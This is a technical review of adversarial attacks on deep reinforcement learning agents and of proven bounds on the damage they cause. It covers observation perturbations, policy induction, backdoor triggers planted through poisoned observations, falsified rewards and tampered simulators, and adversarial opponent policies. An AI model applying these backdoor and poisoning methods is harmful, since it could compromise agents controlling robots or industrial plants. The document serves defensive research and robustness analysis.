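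More seriously, losing at Pong does not show that the agent learned the attacker's policy, because an agent that had learned nothing would also lose. A better test would give the attacker a goal that a poorly trained agent could not reach by accident, and count how often the agent's actions matched π_adv. The attack also never stopped, so the losses could have come from a corrupted policy, from false observations misleading a sound policy, or from both. Separating these causes requires testing the agent with the attack switched off.

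### When agents recover

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (December 2017), Behzadan and Munir tested the effect of altered observations on agents learning the Atari games Pong and Breakout. The attacker knew the network's weights and used FGSM with a budget of 0.004 to try to cause any wrong action, without aiming for a particular policy. The attack began when the agents had almost finished learning, and it altered each observation with a fixed probability of 20%, 40%, 80% or 100%.

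At 20% and 40%, scores declined steadily and then recovered while the attack continued. At 80% and 100%, they did not recover before the experiment ended. When the attack stopped, the agents that had recovered played almost as well as the original ones, while those from the heavier attacks played much worse, so the heavier attacks had damaged the policy itself. This shows that altered observations can ruin learning. The attacker had no target policy, so the experiment did not test whether altered observations can also steer an agent toward one.

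According to Behzadan and Munir, recovery is delayed because the agent can adapt only once its replay memory contains enough altered observations to represent the attack.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, found the same pattern in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Agents recovered at 20% and 40% but not at 80% or 100%. Under the heavier attacks, performance peaked briefly and then collapsed about 50,000 steps after the attack began. The memory held 50,000 experiences, so the last clean ones disappeared at about the same time, which supports the explanation based on replay.

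They also offered a formal argument for a threshold at one half. Let p be the probability that the attacker alters an observation. Altered experiences bias the agent's updates, and Behzadan and Hsu argue that this bias shrinks only if the probability of drawing a clean experience keeps rising. They reduce this condition to a requirement that clean experiences outnumber altered ones:

1 − p > p, so p < 0.5

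That last step requires a further assumption. If p is constant, the clean share of the memory levels off at 1 − p, whether p is 0.2 or 0.8. The argument also depends on every alteration succeeding, so it does not account for the size of the budget. Neither study tested a probability between 40% and 80%, so the true threshold for these agents could lie anywhere in that range.

Other agents may have no such threshold. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (2017), Kos and Song first trained an A3C agent on ordinary Pong, then continued its training with FGSM changes in every frame. The agent regained good performance and resisted changes both larger and smaller than those it had trained on. A3C learns from recent experience instead of a large replay memory, which may have helped, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

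In theory, an attacker can remove information the agent needs from its observations, and no learning algorithm can then recover it. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) analyses an attacker who randomly relabels the states during training, so that the agent sees transitions that differ from the real ones. The proofs assume an agent that builds a model of the transitions and plans with it, which a DQN does not do. Relabelling may also require large changes to the readings. To swap the readings for 42 and 58 cm in the tank, an attacker would have to change each by 16 cm.

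### Two opposite results on exploration

As an agent takes fewer random actions, it becomes more likely to take the action an altered observation is meant to induce. In the first policy induction paper, Behzadan and Munir proposed defending against this with an exploration rate that could rise again when performance fell.

Their next studies compared two existing methods, ε-greedy and NoisyNet, which adds randomness to the network's weights. The December 2017 study favoured ε-greedy. Six months later, *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) favoured NoisyNet.

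| | December 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Pong, Breakout | Enduro, Assault, "Blackout" |
| Perturbation budget | 0.004 | 1/255, or about 0.0039 |
| Agents attacked after training | Mainly agents trained under attack | Agents trained without attack |
| Attacker's knowledge after training | White-box | White-box and black-box |
| Result after training | ε-greedy did better | NoisyNet suffered less |
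| Attack during training | White-box, aimed at any wrong action | Black-box, aimed at a chosen policy |
| Result during training | ε-greedy fell less far, NoisyNet recovered sooner | NoisyNet suffered less |

The agents' training is a more likely explanation for the reversal than the budgets, which differ by only 2%. In December, ε-greedy agents took longer to reach their low point, so they saw more altered observations before they recovered. Behzadan and Munir suggest that this taught the agents to handle a wider range of attacks. If so, both results could be correct, because the December test measured how much each agent had learned from being attacked, while the June test measured how well agents resisted an attack they had never seen.

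The December paper counts against this reconciliation because it also includes agents trained without any attack and reports that ε-greedy did better "in all cases". If that covers the agents trained without attack, the two studies' results conflict even for agents that had the same kind of training. "Blackout" may also be a misprint for Breakout, in which case their results conflict on a game that both studies used.

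Behzadan and Munir also measured success differently in the two studies, comparing average scores under attack in December and how much harm the attack did in June. An agent that starts with a higher score can lose more points and still finish ahead. The June study trained only two agents of each kind per game, so differences between training runs could have influenced the outcome. The June paper cites the December one but does not explain the conflict.

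Behzadan and Munir attribute the June result to random weights, which they say make it harder to transfer an attack from a replica. This fits the black-box tests, but it does not directly explain why NoisyNet also did better against an attacker who knew the weights. The same explanation could apply if the agent drew new noise after the attacker calculated the change, because the attacker would then have targeted a slightly different network.

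Other exploration rules have had less testing. Behzadan and Hsu designed one that favours the actions the network rates worst, since an attacker would most like to force those. In CartPole, an attacking agent did less damage to a policy trained this way and needed more altered observations to do it. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) examined false rewards instead of false observations, and ε-greedy held up better than softmax, which gives higher-rated actions a higher probability. Lower exploration rates were safer, and so were rates that changed during training. Attacks with a probability above 40% destroyed every policy within a few steps.

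These experiments show that anyone comparing ε-greedy with NoisyNet has to state whether the agents trained under attack, because that may reverse the result. They do not establish that either method is safer in general.

### The choice of learning algorithm

The learning algorithm may also matter, although most of the evidence comes from attacks on agents that had already been trained. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) compared DQN with A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a policy can change in one update. They used Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command, and gave all the agents the same network architecture.

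Every algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases, a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more, although a change that small disappears when the image is stored with the usual 256 brightness levels. A3C and TRPO were generally more resistant than DQN, most clearly on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders when the attacker could change every pixel slightly.

The DQN's abrupt switching between nearly tied actions may be one reason, but the attacks were not identical. FGSM needs a smooth output, so Huang and colleagues converted the DQN's Q-values into probabilities to calculate the changes. They also compared few agents. They trained five for each game and algorithm but kept at most the best three, and only one A3C agent for Seaquest met their standard.

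Agents trained with the same algorithm can differ widely in how easily an attacker can control their actions. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) reports attempts to impose chosen actions on two groups of DQN agents. The average success rate was between 49% and 61% for agents in one group, which had trained on 200 million frames, and between 86% and 95% for agents in the other, which had trained on 80 million. The groups also differed in other ways. Because results can vary this much within one algorithm, a ranking of algorithms based on three agents or fewer is uncertain.

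Newer comparisons also show no consistent winner. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports results for two algorithms with added protection against false observations: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later relative of TRPO, and soft actor-critic (SAC). On one task with a budget of 0.15, the worst average score under any of the attacks was 2,839 for PPO and 2,026 for SAC. On another with a budget of 0.05, it was 281 for PPO and 5,180 for SAC.

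That PPO agent scored 4,323 without an attack and about 4,000 against attackers trained with PPO, so it would have looked safe if those had been the only tests. Attackers trained with SAC cut its score below 300. An agent that does well against several attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to one that nobody tried.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested DQN, PPO and SAC on a simulated moon landing and a motorway driving task, with 192 combinations of attack and defence. Resistance varied substantially between the two tasks, and some common defences did more harm than the attacks. Averaging the last three observations worked consistently well. However, the attack budget ε limits the largest single change for agents with a few distinct actions and the overall length of the change for agents with continuous actions, so the same ε does not mean the same attack for every agent.

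### Hidden triggers

The attacks described so far aim to make an agent generally worse or to replace its policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that behaves like a well-trained policy unless its trigger is present, in which case it follows a second policy designed to fail.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted the first such triggers in deep reinforcement learning agents, using an actor-critic algorithm and six Atari games. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of the screen. During training, the attacker occasionally added the patch and falsified the reward, setting it to 1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and −1 otherwise. A stronger version of the attack also replaced some of the agent's actions.

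The attacker poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%. Afterwards, the agents took the attacker's chosen action 99–100% of the time when they saw the patch. In Breakout, they lost a life after an average of 24 to 26 steps with the patch on screen, compared with 723 for an ordinary agent. That is little more than the time between two hits, so they typically missed the ball on one of its next returns. Without the patch, they lasted 621 to 660 steps, about the same as the ordinary agent's 613 in that test, so testing them only without the patch would not have revealed the attack.

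Unlike the agents that recovered when 40% of their observations were false, an agent trained on observations containing the patch can't correct what it learned about the patch through ordinary experience, because ordinary observations never contain it. The attacker also supplies the rewards for the observations that do contain it, so no true reward corrects what the agent learned.

Kiourti and colleagues found that defences designed for image classifiers worked poorly on reinforcement learning agents. One defence looks for poisoned examples that form a separate group in the training data, but the poisoned examples were too few to stand out. Another, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs possible triggers from the trained network. It roughly recovered the real patch when the trigger made the agent take one chosen action, but failed when the trigger made the agent act at random.

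Later attacks need less access or leave fewer traces. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes SleeperNets, which selects the observations and rewards to poison after a training episode ends but before the agent learns from them. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) presents two attacks that do not tamper with the environment. One hides in the software that stores the agent's recent experience. It survived defences based on retraining, which is plausible because the same software would supply the retraining data. The other edits the weights of a trained network and needs no training data.

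*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) introduces Daze, an attack that plants a backdoor by subtly changing how a simulator behaves. It does not need to alter or even observe the agent's rewards. Daze has a theoretical guarantee of success, and it produced the first backdoor to carry over from a simulator to a real robot. Companies that train agents in simulation, as ENEOS did, therefore have to protect the simulator as well as the plant's sensors. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar risk with world models, networks that generate training data by predicting what a robot would see. Its attack plants a backdoor in a robot policy through training data generated by a world model that takes written instructions. *TrojanWorld* (2026) also targets agents that rely on world models.

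Physical objects can also serve as triggers. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* used printed patterns to attack a small wheeled robot, although the attacker could influence only part of what the robot sensed. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used common workshop objects to make robot arms drop the parts they were lifting. The attack succeeded in up to 10 of 10 trials, and the arms still completed up to 10 of 10 tasks without the trigger. The arms' policy mapped camera images to movements, but it may not have been trained with reinforcement learning.

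The trigger can also be spread across several observations. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BackdooRL, in which a particular sequence of moves by an opponent activated the hidden behaviour. A defence that searches individual images for suspicious patches would miss this kind of trigger.

Recent defences therefore often work while the agent is running. PolicyGuard checks behaviour step by step, and Plan2Cleanse uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible continuations before choosing an action. This planning needs an accurate simulator, so a defender who reuses the training simulator may inherit any changes an attacker has made to it.

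## What must a bound state that attack experiments cannot?

An attack experiment shows that an attacker can do at least a certain amount of damage, but only a proof can show that no attacker can do more. This matters in practice because some defences that did well in experiments later failed against stronger attacks with the same perturbation budget.

### The request for bounds

In 2017, Behzadan and Munir asked for the "bounds and relationships" between a DQN's vulnerability and its design parameters. The relationships would show how the limit on harm changes when a designer, for example, adds a network layer or lowers the exploration rate. The designer could then choose a safer design before training, instead of training many agents and attacking each one.

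The defences of the time offered no such guidance. Retraining a network on adversarial examples forces attackers to make larger changes to the input, but nobody can compute every adversarial example, and the retrained network has new ones. Other researchers had recently broken a second method, defensive distillation.

In their 2018 list of open challenges, Behzadan and Munir put "Formal Treatment of Vulnerabilities" first. They wrote that nobody had identified the causes of any of these vulnerabilities, possibly because nobody understood the algorithms' learning dynamics well enough. They also criticised the field's measurements as ad hoc. Studies variously reported the smallest perturbation budget that worked, the number of steps an attack took, the share of perturbations that transferred between networks, or the drop in average score. Results in different units are hard to combine. Even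 when Behzadan and Munir used game scores in both of their own studies of exploration, the two studies reached opposite conclusions.

### Why an attack and a proof answer different questions

Let V be the value of a policy without an attack and V_h its value under attack h. If H is the set of attacks that an attacker could carry out, the worst-case loss is

L = largest V − V_h over all h in H

An experiment with one attack measures one of these differences, so L is at least that large. A ceiling is a number U together with a proof that L ≤ U.

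Consider two hypothetical designs for the same task, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, so that no policy can have a value above 100. Suppose proofs establish that attacks in H can reduce the value of design A by at most 40 and that of design B by at most 90. Design B could still be safer, because A's smaller upper bound may only mean that A is easier to analyse. The true worst-case losses could be 38 for A and 31 for B.

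Now suppose the best known attack on B causes a loss of 30. B's worst-case loss then lies between 30 and 90, and A's lies between 0 and 40. The ranges overlap, so either design could be safer. If someone finds an attack that causes B a loss of 45, A is safer, because no attack in H can cause A a loss of more than 40.

This ranking required both an upper bound on A's loss and a successful attack on B. Two upper bounds would not have been enough, and neither would two attack results. If the best known attacks cause a loss of 10 for A and 45 for B, but nobody has proved an upper bound for A, an undiscovered attack might still cause a loss of 80 for A.

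### A defence that failed against a better attack

The hardest attacks to find are those in which the attacker plans ahead, accepting a small loss now to lead the agent into a worse situation later. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to search for them. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent and the system it controls as a single environment. The attacker sees the true state, its "action" is to choose a false observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and solving it gives the exact worst-case loss if the system is small enough to store in a table. For larger systems, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as the attacker. They put "optimal" in quotation marks because training may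 not find the worst attack.

They tested this attacker on agents that control simulated robots, including a four-legged one called Ant. Some agents were trained with SA-PPO, a version of PPO that penalises a policy if small changes in its observations cause large changes in its output.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, then divided the attacker's task in two. A director learns which way to push the agent's choice of action, and an actor calculates the false observation, within the budget, that pushes the choice furthest that way. This makes the search easier when an agent has many sensor readings and few actions.

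The table gives average scores for Ant with a perturbation budget of 0.15. The maximal action difference attack changes the agent's output as much as possible at each step. Robust Sarsa learns its own estimates of action values and pushes the agent towards actions whose estimated value is low.

| Attack | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 |
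| Maximal action difference | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Robust Sarsa | 268 | 3,412 |
| Learned attacker (Zhang and colleagues) | −872 | 2,511 |
| Director and actor (Sun and colleagues) | −2,580 | −1,296 |

SA-PPO scored higher under the first two attacks than without an attack, so someone who had tested it only with those two would have concluded that they did no harm. It kept at least 58% of its score under each of the six attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, but the seventh attack, the director and actor, took its score below zero. The measured loss more than tripled, from 1,781 under the learned attacker to 5,588. Part of the increase may come from better information, since the director and actor need access to the agent's network and the learned attacker does not.

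Sun and colleagues proved that a perfect director, working with an actor that solves its own problem exactly, would produce the worst attack within the budget. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a director. On another robot, HalfCheetah, their attack reduced an ordinary agent's score only to −356, while the older learned attacker had reduced it to −660. Unless training reaches the optimum, even an attack with a proof of optimality gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage.

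Attacks have continued to improve, though not always by as much. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, gave the attacker an extra reward for exploring, for example by reaching unfamiliar states. Without access to the network, this attack reduced the scores of agents trained with WocaR, a newer defence, by 34% to 54% on three tasks, compared with 29% to 49% for the older learned attacker. The gap could be small because both attacks were close to the worst case or because both failed to exploit the same weakness, and only a ceiling on the possible damage could distinguish these explanations. Zheng and colleagues also tested four versions of their attack, and the most damaging one varied from task to task, even for agents trained with the same defence.

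### A defence that moved the weakness

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by the DQN version of the SA-PPO defence. For each agent, Korkmaz calculated the smallest change to the screen image that would switch the agent's top-rated action, then measured the change's spatial frequencies. A high-frequency pattern varies sharply from pixel to pixel, while a low-frequency one varies gradually across the screen.

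In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the changes that fooled the defended agents were more concentrated at low frequencies. Korkmaz concludes that these agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes than ordinary agents are. The experiment measured switched actions, not lost reward, so it does not show that low-frequency changes would do more damage. But it suggests that testing only with high-frequency noise would lead people to overrate the defence.

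Korkmaz also set pixels to zero one at a time to see which mattered most. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent's most sensitive pixels were in a part of the screen that its character cannot reach. The defended agent's most sensitive pixels were mainly along one column elsewhere on the screen, so training had removed some weak points and created others.

All the switched actions came from changes smaller than 1/255, the size for which the defence offered a certificate. A correct proof rules out a switched action for every observation it covers, so any claim that an agent is certified at 1/255 must specify which observations the certificate covers.

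### An attack with true observations

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, defeated simulated humanoid robots without falsifying any sensor readings. In one of their games, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Each robot observes the positions of the other's joints. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner had trained.

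The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal one. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the runner's failure.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker that had beaten it before. Against a normal blocker, it lost 78% of its games and did worse than the runner that could see its opponent. The attacker had controlled the runner through the same information that helped it in ordinary play.

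A bound in terms of ε does not cover this attack, because the runner's observations are accurate and ε is therefore zero. More training did not solve the problem. When the runner practised against the new blocker, that blocker's success rate fell from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had originally, this time by tripping the runner.

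These win rates also depend on how well the attacker was trained. Gleave and colleagues reported the win rate of the best of five blockers they trained. Zheng and colleagues trained a blocker with the same method and it won 59% of its games, while a blocker trained with their own method won 84%. A tester who had tried only the first method would have underestimated the runner's weakness.

People can influence the systems that industrial controllers regulate. A large electricity customer, for example, could switch equipment on and off to make a voltage controller react, without falsifying any voltage readings. A bound can cover such behaviour if its assumptions describe what people can do to the system. The proof that the tank's water stays between 46 and 54 cm holds for every sequence of withdrawals between 2 and 4 cm a minute, including one that an attacker has planned, but it doesn't cover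 a customer who can draw 8 cm a minute.

### Three kinds of theorem

An upper bound on damage is one of three kinds of theorem that could satisfy the 2017 request. For the tank, the simple policy loses no value if nobody can falsify a reading by more than 6 cm.

A lower bound is the proven minimum amount of corruption an attacker must inject to reach a stated goal, such as raising the tank's water above 60 cm once, starting from normal operation.

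1. The level rises by at most 4 cm a minute, so the valve must open when the level is above 56 cm. It opens only if the gauge reads below 50, which requires an error of more than 6 cm.
2. The level can get above 56 cm only if the valve also opened a minute earlier, at a level above 52 cm. That requires an error of more than 2 cm.
3. The attacker therefore needs more than 8 cm of error in total, however long the attack lasts.

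The earlier attack that held the gauge at 45 cm used errors of 5, 8, 11 and 14 cm, or 38 cm in total. A total of 38 cm can therefore be enough, but the proof shows that 8 cm never is. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the smallest total error an attacker needs, and a proof gives a lower limit. An estimate based only on experiments overstates this minimum whenever an attack with a smaller total error than those tested exists, which makes the system look more secure than it is.

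The third kind of theorem, an impossibility result, covers a whole class of designs. If an attacker can falsify the tank's gauge by up to 10 cm, the attacker can make it read 50 cm at every level from 40 to 60 cm. A controller that relies only on the gauge then cannot tell where in that range the level is, and random differences in consumption will eventually carry the water out of the safe range. No network architecture or amount of training can prevent this, but a second sensor might. Impossibility results can also favour the defender, by proving that no attacker of a certain kind can succeed against any design in the class.

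### Tests for a useful bound

Even if it is correct, a theorem of any of these kinds should first assume a realistic set of attackers to be useful to an engineer. Limits on pixel changes can allow attacks that are impossible in practice and exclude ones that are possible. Gleave and colleagues point out that pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a car's camera sees, but cannot alter arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. A pedestrian can, however, change many pixels a great deal by stepping into the road. For a power network, a realistic assumption might be that attackers can cause large errors at a few buses and none at the others.

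A bound should also state the design parameters it depends on, as the 2017 paper recommended. Network parameters alone may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that moves around a grid using a policy stored in a table, with no neural network. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by only one cell made it run into traps repeatedly and never reach its target. A controller that used its past observations, with eight internal memory states, earned almost the full reward against the same attacker. Memory can therefore matter as much as the smoothness of a network. However, that controller was designed for one known attacker, and a new attacker might still defeat it.

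The bound must also hold for the policy that the agent learned. A theorem about the best possible policy may not apply to a network whose training stopped early. Policy induction attacks change the weights, so a bound calculated for an agent trained on clean data does not apply to a poisoned one. A certificate calculated after training applies to the final weights, but it covers only a stated set of changes. If that set contains only small changes to ordinary observations, it may leave out a backdoor's trigger.

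The bound must not be vacuous either. The tank's highest possible value is 10, so a ceiling of 10 or above gives no information. Design B's ceiling of 90 out of 100 gives some information, but few operators would find it useful.

Finally, engineers must be able to compute the bound before they deploy the agent and again after every update. The exact method of Zhang and colleagues needs a table of states. The Ant robot has 111 sensor readings, so even if each could take only 10 values, the table would need 10¹¹¹ entries.

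### Is it worth looking for bounds?

Gleave and colleagues argue that testing is more practical than verification because existing methods for verifying controllers work only in simple environments where the attacker controls few variables. Training an attacker gives no guarantee, but it works in complex tasks and improves as reinforcement learning improves. Testing can also produce better agents. When Sun and colleagues trained an Ant agent against their own attack, it scored 2,986 under that attack, compared with −1,296 for SA-PPO.

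However, tests do not show when it is safe to stop testing. SA-PPO's results against six attacks did not predict its performance against a seventh, and nobody knows what an eighth would do to the agent that scored 2,986. Tests are good at finding weaknesses, which may be enough for a game, but an operator choosing an alarm threshold for a chemical plant needs a bound on the damage that undiscovered attacks could do.

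Another objection is that bounds are loose. A proof usually has to allow for the worst case at every step, and these allowances add up over time, even if no real attack could achieve all of them together. But a loose bound is still useful if it is lower than the damage the plant can tolerate, or lower than the damage a known attack does to the alternative design. A vacuous bound meets neither condition, and this is a serious risk for deep networks that has to be checked by calculation.

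Making a policy smooth enough to limit the effect of false observations can reduce its performance. Without an attack, SA-PPO scored 3,632 on HalfCheetah, about half of the ordinary agent's 7,117. Under the strongest attacks reported by Zhang, Sun and their colleagues, it scored 2,512, while the ordinary agent fell to −660. Whether the protection is worth the lost performance depends on how likely an attack is, which neither a bound nor a test can measure.

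The most serious objection to a bound is that it may assume the wrong attackers. Gleave and colleagues cite earlier arguments that real attackers need not make only small changes, and that limiting the size of each change is only a convenient approximation of the true worst case. A proof against small changes could therefore create false confidence. Tests have the same problem, since they cover only the attacks someone thought to try. A theorem's assumption is at least explicit, so engineers can check it against the plant or enforce it, for example with a second sensor that exposes any error above a certain size.

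Some bounds can also cover more than one type of attack. Sun and colleagues point out that altering an agent's observations and altering its commands both effectively replace its policy with a different one. A limit on the harm from any given shift in action probabilities would therefore apply to both. It would not apply to the blocker on the ground, which leaves the runner's policy unchanged but changes the situations the runner faces.

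## How does network architecture limit the damage of altered observations?

A network's weights limit how much its output can change when its input changes. A theorem from 2020 uses that limit to bound the reward an attacker can take away, which is close to what Behzadan and Munir had asked for. The bound is usually too high to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, it gives no information once an attacker can shift the agent's action probabilities by slightly more than 1%. Even the best bound of this kind allows half of the largest possible loss at that point, and only facts about the plant can lower it further.

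### The state-adversarial model

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an attacker to the Markov decision process. Each state s has a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent in place of s. The attacker picks one, ν(s), and the agent draws its action from π(· | ν(s)). The reward and the next state still depend on the true state. In the experiments, B(s) contains every observation within the perturbation budget ε of s.

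An older model, the partially observable Markov decision process, also separates states from observations, where each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. This suits random sensor faults but not an attacker, who studies the policy first and would choose different false readings if the designer changed the policy.

For a fixed policy, the value under the worst attack satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

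Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of [ r + γṼ(s′) ], with the action drawn from π(· | ŝ)

Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither part need hold under attack. Their example has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". In state 1, moving on earns 1 and staying earns 0. In states 2 and 3, these rewards are reversed. The attacker can make any state look like any other, and γ is 0.99.

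| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin toss ignores the observations, so the attacker cannot affect it, and from state 1 it beats every deterministic policy. But it is not the best policy from state 2. To earn 100 from there, a policy has to stay regardless of the observation, and such a policy earns nothing in state 1. No policy that relies only on the current observation is best from every starting state, so a designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

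### A ceiling on lost value

Although a best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much any given policy can lose. Let τ be the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all states s and all observations ŝ in B(s). If false readings can raise the probability of opening a valve from 30% to 35% and can cause no larger shift anywhere, τ is 0.05. The theorem states that

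value loss ≤ ατ, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R_max

and R_max is the largest size of any single reward. The square in the formula reflects two effects of a long horizon. The attacker has about 1/(1 − γ) steps in which to cause a wrong action, and the consequences of that action can last for about as long.

With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, α is 19,802. Every value lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce a value by more than 200. The ceiling is vacuous once τ exceeds 200/19,802, or 0.0101, because it is then above 200.

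For a trained DQN, the theorem's τ can only be 0 or 1, because the network assigns a probability of 1 to its top-rated action. It is 0 if no allowed change can switch that action in any state, and 1 if a switch is possible in even one state. The simple policy for the water tank also has a τ of 1, because just below 50 cm the smallest gauge error can switch its action. With the tank's discount factor of 0.9, the theorem's upper bound on the loss is 182, although the highest possible value is 10 and the true loss is zero for errors up to 6 cm.

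### The lowest possible ceiling

A different proof method, called coupling, gives a better formula. It compares two copies of the system that start in the same state. The agent sees true observations in one copy and altered observations in the other.

1. While the copies are in the same state, the two agents' action probabilities differ by at most τ. It is therefore possible to draw the two actions together so that each has the right probabilities and they agree with a probability of at least 1 − τ.
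2. If the actions agree, both copies can make the same random transition and stay together. The probability that the first t + 1 actions all agree is at least (1 − τ)ᵗ⁺¹.
3. The rewards are equal until the first disagreement. After that they can differ by up to 2R_max at each step.
4. The expected difference in reward at step t is therefore at most 2R_max[1 − (1 − τ)ᵗ⁺¹]. Multiplying this by γᵗ and adding up all the steps gives

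value loss ≤ 2R_max · τ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − τ))]

Zhang and colleagues' paper does not include this calculation, but the formula is not new. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compared the value of one policy in two slightly different environments, such as a real system and an imperfect model of it. Their theorem applies to an observation attack because, with the original policy held fixed, the attack has the same effect as a change in how the system responds. If their reward error is τ and their transition error is 2τ, with rewards rescaled to their range, their bound becomes the one above. They also explain that older bounds are so loose because the proofs count the same error in probability again at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1, the most that probability can be.

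| Largest shift in action probabilities (τ) | Ceiling from the 2020 theorem | Ceiling from coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 183.5 |
| 1 | 19,802 | 200 |

The figures are for γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1. The coupling ceiling never exceeds the true maximum of 200, but a 10% shift already brings it to 92% of that maximum.

No one can improve this formula without adding more information, because some plants lose exactly this much. Consider a plant that earns 1 at every step while it works. One action keeps it running, and the other breaks it permanently, after which it earns −1 at every step, starting with that one. The agent always chooses the safe action when it sees the truth, and false readings give the breaking action a probability of τ. The value loss D then satisfies

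D = (1 − τ)γD + 2τ/(1 − γ)

and the solution is the coupling formula with R_max = 1. Lobel and Parr use essentially the same example to show that their bound is tight.

The plant also shows a small error in α, if total variation distance has its usual meaning of the largest difference in the probability of any event. With γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the plant loses 0.0792, which is more than ατ = 0.06. Replacing the first 1 in the formula for α with 1/(1 − γ) corrects this. At γ = 0.99, the correction raises α by only 1%, from 19,802 to 20,000.

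A tighter upper bound on the loss has to use facts about the plant, such as how quickly it recovers from a wrong action. For the same policy and attack, with γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the loss is 100.5 if the wrong action causes a permanent failure, 17.6 if it causes a ten-step shutdown, and 2 if the plant recovers after a single step.

The same is true of a smoother policy for the tank, in which the probability of opening the valve falls linearly from 1 at 45 cm to 0 at 55 cm. A gauge error of 1 cm then changes that probability by at most 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the coupling ceiling is a loss of 5.3 out of 10, but the actual loss is zero. This is because the valve can open only when the true level is below 56 cm, and one minute of filling adds at most 4 cm. It can shut only when the true level is above 44 cm, and one minute of draining removes at most 4 cm. The proof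 depends on how fast the water level changes, which can't be determined from the policy.

### From layers to action probabilities

Architecture affects these upper bounds through τ, which depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, K. This constant is the largest ratio of change in the network's output to change in its input. If K is 3, changing the observation by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3.

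A network applies its layers in sequence, so their Lipschitz constants multiply. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) sets out this rule for policies and for critics, the networks that estimate values. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds constants and applies an activation function. The constants make no difference to K, and common activation functions such as relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increase a distance. That leaves

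K ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖

where ‖W‖, the spectral norm, is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Ten layers that each double distances allow K to reach 1,024, while ten layers with a norm of 1 keep it at 1 or below.

The product is only an upper limit, because one layer may stretch its input along a direction that does not affect the next layer's output. Computing K exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network.

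The last step is from the network's output to action probabilities. Many policies for continuous control output an average command and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For these,

τ ≤ Kε / (σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 × Kε/σ

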